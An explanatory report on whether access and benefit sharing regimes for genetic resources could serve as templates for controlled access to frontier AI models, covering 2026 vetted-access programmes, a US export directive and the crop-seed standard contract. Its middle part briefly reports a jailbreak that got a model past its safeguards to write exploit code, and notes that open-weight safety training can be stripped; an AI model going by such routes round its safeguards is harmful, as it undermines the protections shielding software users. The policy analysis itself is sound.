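# Access and benefit sharing regimes as templates for controlled access to frontier AI models

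## What is access and benefit sharing, and what would it be a middle path between?

Access and benefit sharing (ABS) is a family of international rules under which the holder of a resource supplies it on agreed terms and the user returns a share of the resulting benefits. Governments wrote these rules for biological resources such as wild plants, crop seeds, microbes and, later, influenza viruses. A newer question is whether similar rules could govern access to frontier AI models, the most capable in existence at a given time. Their developers can keep a model on their own computers or publish it for anyone to download, and many people dislike both options.

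### The bargain of 1992

Access and benefit sharing (ABS) grew out of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty opened for signature at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro and in force since December 1993. The treaty aims to conserve nature, to ensure it is used sustainably, and to divide fairly the gains from genetic resources, meaning hereditary material from plants, animals or microbes that has actual or potential value. The third aim arose from an old grievance over what campaigners call biopiracy. In *Large Looting Models*, Thomas traces biopiracy from the collectors who carried off plants to stock rubber plantations to the biotechnology companies that smuggled out DNA samples.

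Article 15 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, *Access to Genetic Resources*, sets out the terms of the trade in seven short paragraphs. It starts from the sovereign rights of states over their natural resources, so each national government decides who may have access. A user needs that government's prior informed consent, meaning permission given in advance and with knowledge of the intended use, unless the government waives it. The provider and user then agree on a contract, called mutually agreed terms, that sets out what the user may do and what the user owes. In return for access, the provider country gets a fair share of the research results and of the benefits from commercial and other use.

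Provider countries also take on duties. They must "endeavour to create conditions to facilitate access" for environmentally sound uses. The wording is soft, but it does mean that a government should not simply refuse access. Researchers should work with the provider country's scientists and, where possible, inside that country. EED and WWF (2011), a German church development agency and a conservation group, count three of these principles as new in international law: state sovereignty over genetic resources, prior informed consent as a condition of access, and direct negotiation between provider and user. The Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary agreement of 2010, added more detailed procedures.

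### One plant, from hillside to pharmacy

Suppose a botanist at a European university wants leaves from a shrub that grows in the hills of a tropical country, because villagers there put them on infected wounds. She writes to the country's national focal point, the office that tells outsiders which permits they need. It directs her to the competent national authority, which can grant permission. She explains what she wants to collect and why. The permit she receives before collecting any leaves is the prior informed consent. Since the villagers' knowledge led her to the shrub, she needs their agreement as well.

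The country (the provider) and the university (the user) then make a contract. Its mutually agreed terms allow research only. A laboratory in the provider country will do part of the work, and two of its students will train in Europe. If anyone wants to develop a product, or if the university wants to pass the leaves to someone else (an onward transfer), the parties have to talk again.

Three years later the botanist finds a compound in the leaves that kills bacteria, and a drug company asks for it, so the parties negotiate again. The new terms give the provider country one payment when clinical trials begin, another when a regulator approves the drug, and a royalty of 1% of sales, which would be $2 million a year on annual sales of $200 million. If the trials fail, as trials of new drugs usually do, the country still has the first payment and two trained scientists.

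The roles and permits in this story follow the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Introduction to access and benefit-sharing*, a 2010 guide. Real cases are more complicated. The treaty secretariat's slides, the *Access and benefit-sharing information kit*, describe chains running from a local community through a research institute and a foreign university to a private company, with "rarely one provider and one user". Material collected for pure research can end up in a product.

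The same slides describe the case of Hoodia, a succulent that the San peoples of southern Africa had used for centuries to stave off hunger and thirst. In 1996 South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research patented active compounds from the plant without first obtaining the San's consent, as it should have. It later licensed the compounds to large pharmaceutical companies for an appetite suppressant. The San's consent came only after an outcry from campaign groups and in the press led to an agreement, which gave them milestone payments during development, royalties if a product reached the market, and funds for education and training.

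Hoodia also shows that providers can receive more than money. Monetary benefits include royalties, milestone payments and licence fees. Non-monetary benefits include training, equipment, research data, participation in the project and a supply of the finished product. The secretariat's guide lists scientific infrastructure, new research programmes, trained scientists and drug-discovery work among the returns from a bioprospecting programme that began in Panama in 1998. These benefits don't depend on a drug ever being sold, so for a poor country they may be worth more than the monetary ones.

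The botanist's deal was between one provider and one user. That is manageable for one shrub, but not when many parties need many samples, since 50 provider countries and 200 users could need up to 10,000 separate contracts. The alternative is a multilateral system, a shared pool with one set of terms for everybody who contributes or takes material. Governments built one for crop seeds because a plant breeder may cross material from many countries to get a single variety. The drawback is that a provider in a pool can no longer refuse access to its own sample or bargain over the terms. Thomas objects to pooled payment for this reason, arguing that it cuts the link between the people who look after a resource and the company that profits from it.

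### What a developer can release

The main ingredients of an AI model are its code, its training data and its weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they hold what the model has learned. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, explain why control depends on the weights. A competent team that has only the code and the data can rebuild an equivalent model if it can pay for the computing power, but almost no one can do so for the largest models. Anyone who has the weights, the code and suitable computers avoids that expense and can run the model, retrain it for new purposes and pass it on, with no oversight from its developers.

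People often call a model "open source" when its developer has published only the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such models "open-weight" instead, because a fully open release would also include the data and the code. There are several other options between full secrecy and full openness. Solaiman (2023) distinguished six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Later writers have drawn the lines in slightly different places, and five options are enough here.

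| Release option | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Nothing | Everything |
| Hosted access | Answers, through an app or a programming interface | Monitor use, refuse requests, close accounts |
| Managed access | More or less, depending on who they are and what they want it for | Vet users beforehand, and keep whatever control the form of access allows |
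| Weights under licence | A copy, with conditions on its use | Take a user to court, if the breach comes to light |
| Weights free to all | A copy | Publish a newer model |

The big step in this table is between the third and fourth rows. The developer can still reverse its decision to grant access in the first three rows, but from the fourth row on it has only legal remedies, which have not been very effective so far. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites Meta, whose licence for its open-weight models forbade military use. People allegedly used the models for Chinese military purposes anyway.

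Managed access depends on who the user is, so it does not fit neatly on a single scale from closed to open. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks the decision down into which group gets which kind of access to which component of the model. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) turns this into a grid. The rows are governments, trusted auditors, researchers and the public, and the columns are kinds of access, from a chat window to a download of the weights. A developer would fill in each cell after testing what that group could do with that kind of access.

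AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, already works roughly like this. Carter and Butchello report that anyone can use a version of it on the company's servers, while users who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

### The argument over open weights

The main case for open weights is that they spread both the benefits of AI and the power over it. Someone who holds a copy can adapt it to a language, a legal system or a hospital that the developer never thought about, and nobody can switch it off from abroad. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that adapting open models gives poorer countries most of the developmental value of AI at a fraction of the cost of training their own. He points to Apertus, a Swiss model with open weights, data and training methods, as something any country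 can build on. Independent researchers can also examine an open model for faults that its developer missed. The economic evidence is thin. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models and had to infer their value from older work on open-source software. There are strong signs of use, though. The software platform GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

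The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can take the release back. A developer can train a hosted model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and can watch for people trying to get around the refusal. Once the weights are public, anyone can strip out that training cheaply, and Özcan and colleagues note that users can also weaken it by accident when they retrain a model for a harmless purpose. One developer's mistake also affects everyone for as long as copies exist, and one company's caution doesn't bind others. In 2025 Anthropic flagged a potentially high risk that its closed model Claude Opus 4 could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Within weeks the Chinese company DeepSeek had updated its open-weight model R1, which outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks, though these do not measure weapons risk directly. As of July 2025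 nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model, but the worry is about more capable models, whose weights will already be public by the time evidence of such misuse appears.

The effect of restricting access to a closed model depends largely on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Research by Epoch AI in 2024, which Özcan and colleagues cite, put the gap at roughly 5 to 22 months depending on the task. If a comparable open model appears within a year, the restriction only delays wider access by up to a year, though that delay can matter a great deal to someone who has to patch a power grid.

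### The middle position

The search for a middle path has a fairly clear starting point in Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), in which a developer gives people "controlled, arm's length interactions" with a system without handing it over. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities out of general circulation while people go on using the safe ones. For this to work, the developer has to restrict how people use the model and stop them from undoing the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. The second requirement is why the developer doesn't release the weights. Hosted access has since become the usual way to sell a frontier model, so the idea no longer sounds radical. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) already called the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy".

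*Beyond the Binary* goes further towards openness. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open. A model that crosses a danger threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to credentialed researchers, who could download it under security rules like those of the UK Biobank, a store of health data. Other researchers could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that gives them no access to the weights. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and the tests. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers, in which case most of the world would go without them.

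When credentialed researchers can download the weights, one careless colleague could release them to the public, so the scheme is only as secure as its least secure recipient. Sandboxes avoid this risk, but somebody has to pay for them. Carter and Butchello propose four risk levels for AI tools in biology and would publish only tools at the lowest level without restriction. They see an advantage in keeping the model in one place, because a developer who can watch what users do can be less strict about who they are, and so may let more people in.

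Unlike ABS, none of these schemes requires users to share benefits. They set out who may use a model and how, in order to prevent harm, and ask nothing of users beyond good behaviour. ABS has almost the opposite emphasis. The botanist's permit exists mainly so that her host country gets its share, and the only test of purpose in Article 15 is whether a use is environmentally sound. A version of ABS for AI models would have to keep dangerous users out and send benefits back, and it is not obvious that one contract can do both.

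The present arrangements also let the developer decide who gets access. In 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to around 40 technology firms and selected institutions and withheld it from everyone else. A commentary in UN Today observed that no government had mandated the choice and no international body oversaw it. It concluded that neither open access nor company-controlled access "seems stable."

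### Who would be the provider?

Nobody seems to have published a full proposal for an ABS regime covering access to AI models. Writers mostly make the connection in passing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants an international AI agency that would promote "research, access and benefit-sharing" while it monitors safety, but he bases its design on the nuclear agencies and mentions the biodiversity rules only briefly. Stauffacher's scheme, in which countries accept binding obligations on extreme risks in return for access to AI, comes close to ABS in substance. His model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised peaceful technology to states that accepted its restrictions, and he concedes that much of the Global South thinks this promise was not kept. A separate literature, including *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek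 and colleagues, 2025), covers how AI's gains might reach poorer countries.

The open question is whether ABS-style rules could let outsiders use frontier models on agreed terms, with a return that both sides accept, and hold up better than either keeping models closed or offering them as free downloads. The first difficulty is deciding who counts as the "provider", which is clear for a plant but has two possible answers for an AI model.

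One possible provider is whoever supplied the training data. The AI company is then in the drug company's position, having made a product from other people's material, and access to the finished model could be part of what it owes them. Writers who seriously apply ABS to AI tend to start from data. *Preventing AI Extractivism* (Schulz and Loewen-Colón, 2026) applies it, together with Indigenous data justice, to the governance of AI data. *The new era of data colonialism*, a commentary in the Botswana newspaper Mmegi, suggests Nagoya-style benefit sharing for data that foreign companies collect. Thomas sees a precedent in a 2024 decision under the Convention. That decision lists AI companies among the users of genetic sequence data who should pay into a common fund.

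At least one AI company already signs contracts of this sort. Basecamp Research, a British firm, trains biological models on samples collected under agreements with communities and national parks, and promises them a small share of any product's profits. Thomas argues that nobody outside the company can trace which training data led to which product, and that for now the value lies in the data collection itself, which attracts investors but earns the communities nothing. Tracing would be far harder for a general model trained on a large part of the internet.

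The other candidate is whoever holds the model. This fits how access works in practice much better, since the company has the weights, decides who may use them and writes the terms. But the benefits would then flow the wrong way. Under ABS the user pays the provider, so a health ministry in a poor country that built a diagnostic tool on a frontier model would owe a share of the gains to one of the richest companies in the world. An ordinary software licence can already arrange that without a treaty. To keep the purpose of ABS, the model's holder would have to give benefits as well as access, and the user would have to give something other than money in return, such as accepting the risk obligations that Stauffacher has in mind. Article 15 doesn't settle which candidate to choose, because it rests on a state's sovereign right over its natural resources, and neither a scraped web page nor a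 company's weights is a natural resource.

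## Who gets restricted AI models today, and who decides?

In practice, the companies that hold the weights already behave like providers. Since April 2026, two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have limited their most capable hacking tools to users they have vetted, and the US government has stepped in twice to narrow access further. All of these schemes give users hosted access, on the developer's own computers or those of a large cloud company, and nobody outside gets the weights.

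### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but did not make it generally available. The model is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, which helps both the people who fix software and the people who break into it. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give the first group a head start.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, all headquartered in the United States. Nine are technology or security companies, such as Microsoft, Apple and CrowdStrike, and the other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, bringing the total to about 50. Under the loose stated criterion, partners were to be responsible for infrastructure that billions of people depend on and were to use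 the model for defensive work.

Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Split evenly among the first 50 partners, the credits would come to $2 million each, so many partners probably paid little at first. Anthropic asked for no share of the partners' gains. It promised to publish what it learned so that the rest of the industry could benefit.

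Outsiders also gain something from this arrangement. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Peru that has no part in Glasswing gets the repair too. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. By then the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking them, reporting them and getting repairs installed, and the hospital is no safer until that work is done.

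On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. They included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting. Anthropic also described its criterion more precisely this time, saying that a successful attack on a partner's code had to be potentially catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The electricity company of a country with ten million inhabitants would fall short of that figure even if the whole country depended on it, while a software vendor with customers worldwide would easily exceed it.

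Anthropic acknowledged that 200 partners were not enough, writing that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. It also expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. So the restriction was meant only to allow time for repair work, and its value depends on how much of that work gets done before comparable models are widely available.

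### The directive of 12 June

A week after the expansion, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards removed, and only Glasswing partners could use it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, a million tokens cost $10 for input and $50 for output on either model, which was 40% of what Anthropic had charged for Mythos Preview.

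Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company said that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that even the National Security Agency, which was using the latest Mythos, was affected.

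The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of US export control powers against a particular frontier model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, it warned businesses that logins were only part of the problem. Many companies have built AI models into their sales software or coding tools, which send requests to the model in the background. If a foreign employee in Chicago uses such a tool, the law may treat that as an export. A company would therefore have to trace every way a foreign employee could reach the model, including ways the employee doesn't know about.

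The government said little in public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic said that the letter cited national security without giving details, and that officials told it only verbally that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

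It later emerged that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It said that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large financial interest in the result.

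Outside experts disagreed about the order's purpose. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to relax limits on military uses of its models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as something like a munition. There is no published standard for when the government may act, so neither hostility nor caution can be ruled out as the motive.

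The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, all of them American according to Anthropic. On 30 June the Commerce Department ended all the controls, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic was then still discussing with the government how to extend Mythos 5 access to its other partners in the US and abroad.

As concessions, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, computing power for government research, and advance copies of its threat reports. The department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts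 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

This looks a little like the bargain in the Convention on Biological Diversity, because a state permitted access and received benefits in return. But that state was the developer's own, the United States, and the foreign users who had lost access got nothing beyond regaining the model.

Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreaks, though the proposal doesn't bind any government. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how much work it takes to use and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests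 are right, the Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure.

### OpenAI's programme for defenders

OpenAI initially chose users mainly by checking that they were who they claimed to be, whereas Anthropic had considered how much damage an attack on a partner would do. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and in April it announced plans to extend it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company wants to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access" and to rely on objective criteria such as identity checks, which it would automate over time. The company did not think it right for anyone to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

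The difference was smaller at the top of the range. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI offered it first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also warned that it might limit customers who wanted no record of their use, because it would know less about what they were doing.

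Automated checks can also be arbitrary. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and still being refused access. A support agent replied that the company could not override or explain the result, and that the process allowed no retries or appeals. Support staff later agreed to keep reviewing his case through a ticket. The researcher added that Anthropic's equivalent programme had approved him instantly. This is one man's complaint, but the reply about appeals described how the process worked.

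In late June the government intervened in OpenAI's releases too. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing a single unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

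OpenAI confirmed most of this the next day in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). It said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and had told the government who was taking part. That is a little weaker than "government-approved", and it leaves open whether officials could have rejected a partner. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and partners abroad.

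OpenAI could formally have refused the request. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework in which companies give the government up to 30 days of early access to some frontier models, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But the request came two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's best models offline, so refusing would have been risky. The White House cleared the wider launch in early July, and OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The limited preview had lasted about two weeks.

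In August OpenAI added two tiers to Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the general GPT-5.6 Sol model without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red as access to a specialised model that can test whether an exploit works. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September, promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the United States and elsewhere. That is ten times the credits Anthropic offered in April, and both are the companies' own pledges.

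The newest model in the programme, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. To use it, an organisation needs Daybreak Red and then a further approval for this model, according to *GPT-6-Cyber*, an entry in TrustList's software directory. It costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens.

### Governments outside the United States

Allied governments have no settled place in these arrangements, and one that relies on a company's goodwill for access can lose it with the next version. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June. By September, Anthropic had reportedly left the institute out of testing for the next version, Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, calls this the first time the institute had missed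 the pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models.

The European Union and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also sought access to Mythos. Under Anthropic's current rules, a European agency can apply with the same forms and evidence as any other government team. If it wanted the highest tier, for testing power grids or payment systems, Anthropic would review its application together with the US government. The agency's access would then depend on the consent of a foreign company and, to some degree, a foreign state.

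### The terms in force at the end of 2026

Access to Mythos has become much easier since April. In August Anthropic began letting customers of its scanning product use Mythos 5 to search their own code. They received a list of flaws and suggested repairs but could not ask the model for anything else. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from direct access, where users can try to steer the model towards harm. The company also set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security.

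In October Anthropic opened direct access to applicants. The latest version, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price. Organisations apply through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

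Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the cybersecurity terms as they stood on 2 December. The terms have three tiers, and higher tiers relax more safeguards.

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to security breaches. Individuals are eligible, including freelance researchers who find flaws for rewards. Applicants need a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of their work, and may also need to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Eight months earlier, only people working for one of about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model.

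Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by carrying out authorised attacks on them. They have to prove their competence, for instance with professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test, and run background checks on staff. They get at most 75 users. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as flight systems, power grids and transfers between banks, and allows at most 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier in depth with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into it without needing new approval for current models.

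The October version of the page, also titled *Cyber Verification Program*, lists reasons why an organisation might not get access. These include work that is not defensive and an identity that Anthropic can't confirm. Anthropic also considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone diverts the capability or compels the organisation to share its access, so an applicant with a spotless record could be refused because of the country it works in. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

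Members may not freely pass on their access. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and a security firm needs separate approval for each service in which it uses Mythos for clients. The firm's own staff must operate the model, and clients may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. The botanist in the earlier example faced much the same rule when a drug company asked for her leaves.

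Users provide information as well as money in exchange for access. Anthropic keeps the prompts sent to Mythos-class models, and the answers, for 30 days to check for misuse, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Businesses disliked this, and on 23 November Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep the records on their own servers. The verification programme's terms still described storage in a customer's own cloud as a future option for eligible organisations.

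A refused applicant may apply again after seven days. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's form, *Request Daybreak Access*, also requires members to answer further questions after they join. Neither company asks users for a share of what they earn with the model.

| Scheme | Who decides | Published criteria | Remedy after a refusal | What the recipient owes |
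|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to June 2026 | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government by June | Importance of the software, harm from a successful attack, security requirements | None announced | Token fees beyond the free credits, defensive use only |
| Anthropic's verification programme, December 2026 | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Identity, type of work, security controls, legal environment, final customer | A new application after seven days | Token fees, records of use, security controls, no onward use without approval |
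| OpenAI's Daybreak, November 2026 | OpenAI | Identity and professional use, with a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber | No appeal under the earlier trusted access checks, according to support staff | Token fees, further information on request |
| US directive, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Nationality of the user, with no published test for choosing the model | Negotiation by the developer | Nothing from users, but early access and research support from the developer |

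## How does the standard contract for crop seeds work?

The genebanks that supply plant breeders with the main food crops send out seed under the standard material transfer agreement (SMTA), a fixed contract that governments adopted in 2006. A student in Nairobi accepts the same terms as a multinational seed company. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI write their own access terms and can change them when they like. Users have accepted the SMTA more than 116,000 times. Some of the reasons genebanks have distributed so much seed under the contract also help explain why it has raised very little money.

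### Which seeds are in the pool

The contract comes from the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the Plant Treaty), which set up the multilateral system, the shared pool for crop seeds. Governments adopted the treaty through the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in 2001, and it came into force in 2004. By late 2025 it had 155 parties, according to *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks.

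The pool covers a fixed list of 35 groups of food crops and 29 forage plants. The list includes wheat, rice and maize but not soybeans or tomatoes. For the listed crops, each government contributes the seed that it controls and that is in the public domain, mostly the national genebank's collection. Companies' breeding lines and farmers' own seed are included only if their owners volunteer them. CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research centres, has added nearly all of its collections under separate agreements.

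By 2025 the pool held about 2.6 million accessions (distinct samples in a collection), up from 1.2 million in 2013, according to FAO's *Report on Implementation and Operations of the Multilateral System* (2025). This is a little under half of what genebanks worldwide report holding. Contributions are uneven. The United States has listed 526,000 accessions, about a fifth of the pool, while all of Africa accounts for 7%. Morocco reports almost 72,000 accessions in storage but has listed none as available. Argentina and Türkiye have also listed none, and Britain has listed about 2% of its holdings. Some of these gaps may just be missing paperwork, but breeders still can't order unlisted samples.

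### What the user agrees to

Suppose a wheat breeder at a seed company wants 60 old varieties that might resist a fungus. Sixty samples is about the average for one contract. She picks them from an online catalogue and clicks to accept the terms, though at some genebanks accepting the seed packet also counts as agreement. The genebank must send the seed promptly, free or at cost, along with the information it has about each sample. She doesn't have to negotiate terms or get a permit from the countries where the varieties came from.

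Article 6 of the contract lists her obligations, and ECPGR's *Standard Material Transfer Agreement*, the version used by a European network of genebanks, gives the full wording. She may use the seed for research, breeding and training for food and agriculture, but not for drugs, chemicals or other industrial products. If her company stores the seed, the company must offer it to others on the same terms. The company must also share any research results that aren't confidential.

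Another clause bars the recipient from claiming patents or other rights that would limit access to the material, or to its genetic parts, "in the form received". So a company cannot patent a variety it received from the genebank and then stop others from ordering it. It can patent a new variety bred from that material, but the payment rule may then apply. The wording is ambiguous about cases in between, such as a single gene that the company has isolated from the sample.

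The rule on onward transfer is probably the cleverest part of the contract, because it passes the obligations to each new recipient without anyone having to police them. If the breeder passes the original seed to a university, she must do so under a new SMTA and notify the Governing Body, the assembly of the treaty's parties. After that, she is not responsible for what the university does. The university now owes the same duties she did, and so will anyone who gets the seed from it.

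Half-finished breeding lines follow nearly the same rule. The breeder decides whether to share them and can add commercial terms, including a price. But she has to identify the genebank material in them, and the next recipient still has to sign a new contract. An FAO advisory committee considers that this contract must contain the full, unmodified standard text. About 18% of all recorded contracts cover material still under development.

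The chain of contracts stops when a variety goes on sale, because the SMTA doesn't require the company to bind the people who buy its finished seed. A rival that buys a bag of the new wheat can breed from it without signing an SMTA, provided the law otherwise allows it. For seeds this is mostly deliberate, since the treaty was meant to let finished varieties circulate. As a result, the duty to bind the next recipient covers research material much better than products.

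### Who can enforce it

If the seed company breaks the contract, the genebank that supplied the seed has little reason to sue. It loses no money, because any payment would have gone to a common fund, and it may not have a legal budget. The farmers who would have benefited from the fund are not parties to the contract.

The treaty's negotiators gave rights to a third-party beneficiary, an outside body that can enforce a contract it did not sign. FAO fills this role on behalf of the pool as a whole. It can demand information and seed samples from either side, and it can start a dispute on its own initiative. The parties must first negotiate, and may then try mediation. If that fails, either side or FAO can take the case to binding arbitration. If the parties can't agree on an arbitration body, the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce apply.

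Arbitrators would apply general principles of law, including a published set of principles for international commercial contracts, together with the treaty's aims, rather than any one country's law. A genebank in the Philippines and a breeder in Brazil therefore don't have to trust each other's courts.

FAO can use these powers only if it learns that something is wrong. Genebanks periodically report their contracts to the Governing Body, and a company that owes money must report its sales within 60 days of the end of each year. The public figures are totals, so outsiders cannot look up who received what. Third World Network, a campaign group that generally sides with developing countries, reports that African governments and Argentina called for full details of every signed contract. The African group also wanted to know which international institution had allegedly handed over seed without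 a contract. At the Governing Body's November 2025 session in Lima, Morocco proposed, as a compromise, that only the Governing Body would see the details, in confidence where appropriate. Canada opposed this, and delegates deleted the clause.

### Who has to pay

The breeder's company owes a share of its sales only if the variety it sells incorporates the genebank material and is not "available without restriction to others for further research and breeding". The restriction can be legal, contractual or technical. A patent that stops rivals from crossing the variety with their own would count, and so would a sales contract that bans breeding.

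The rate is 1.1% of sales less 30%, which comes to 0.77% whether the 30% is taken off the sales or off the payment. "Sales" means gross income from the seed, including sales by the company's affiliates and licensees. It doesn't include grain that farmers grow from the seed and sell for food.

A company can instead choose a flat rate of 0.5% on everything it sells of that crop, for an initial ten years. It then pays on all its wheat seed, including varieties with no genebank material in them and varieties that anyone may breed from. In return it no longer has to work out which varieties fall under the first rule. For a new wheat variety with sales of $10 million a year, the possibilities look like this:

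| Situation | Calculation | Owed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals may not breed from the variety | 1.1% of $10 million is $110,000, less 30% | $77,000 |
| Rivals may breed from it freely | Exempt | Nothing, though the contract encourages a gift |
| Flat rate, and the company sells no other wheat | 0.5% of $10 million | $50,000 |
| Flat rate, and the company sells $40 million of wheat seed in all | 0.5% of $40 million | $200,000 |

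If the company would otherwise owe money only on this variety, the flat rate is cheaper only when the variety brings in more than about 65% of the company's wheat seed sales. A company that sells a broad range of wheats would pay more under the flat rate, and its only benefit would be avoiding the record-keeping.

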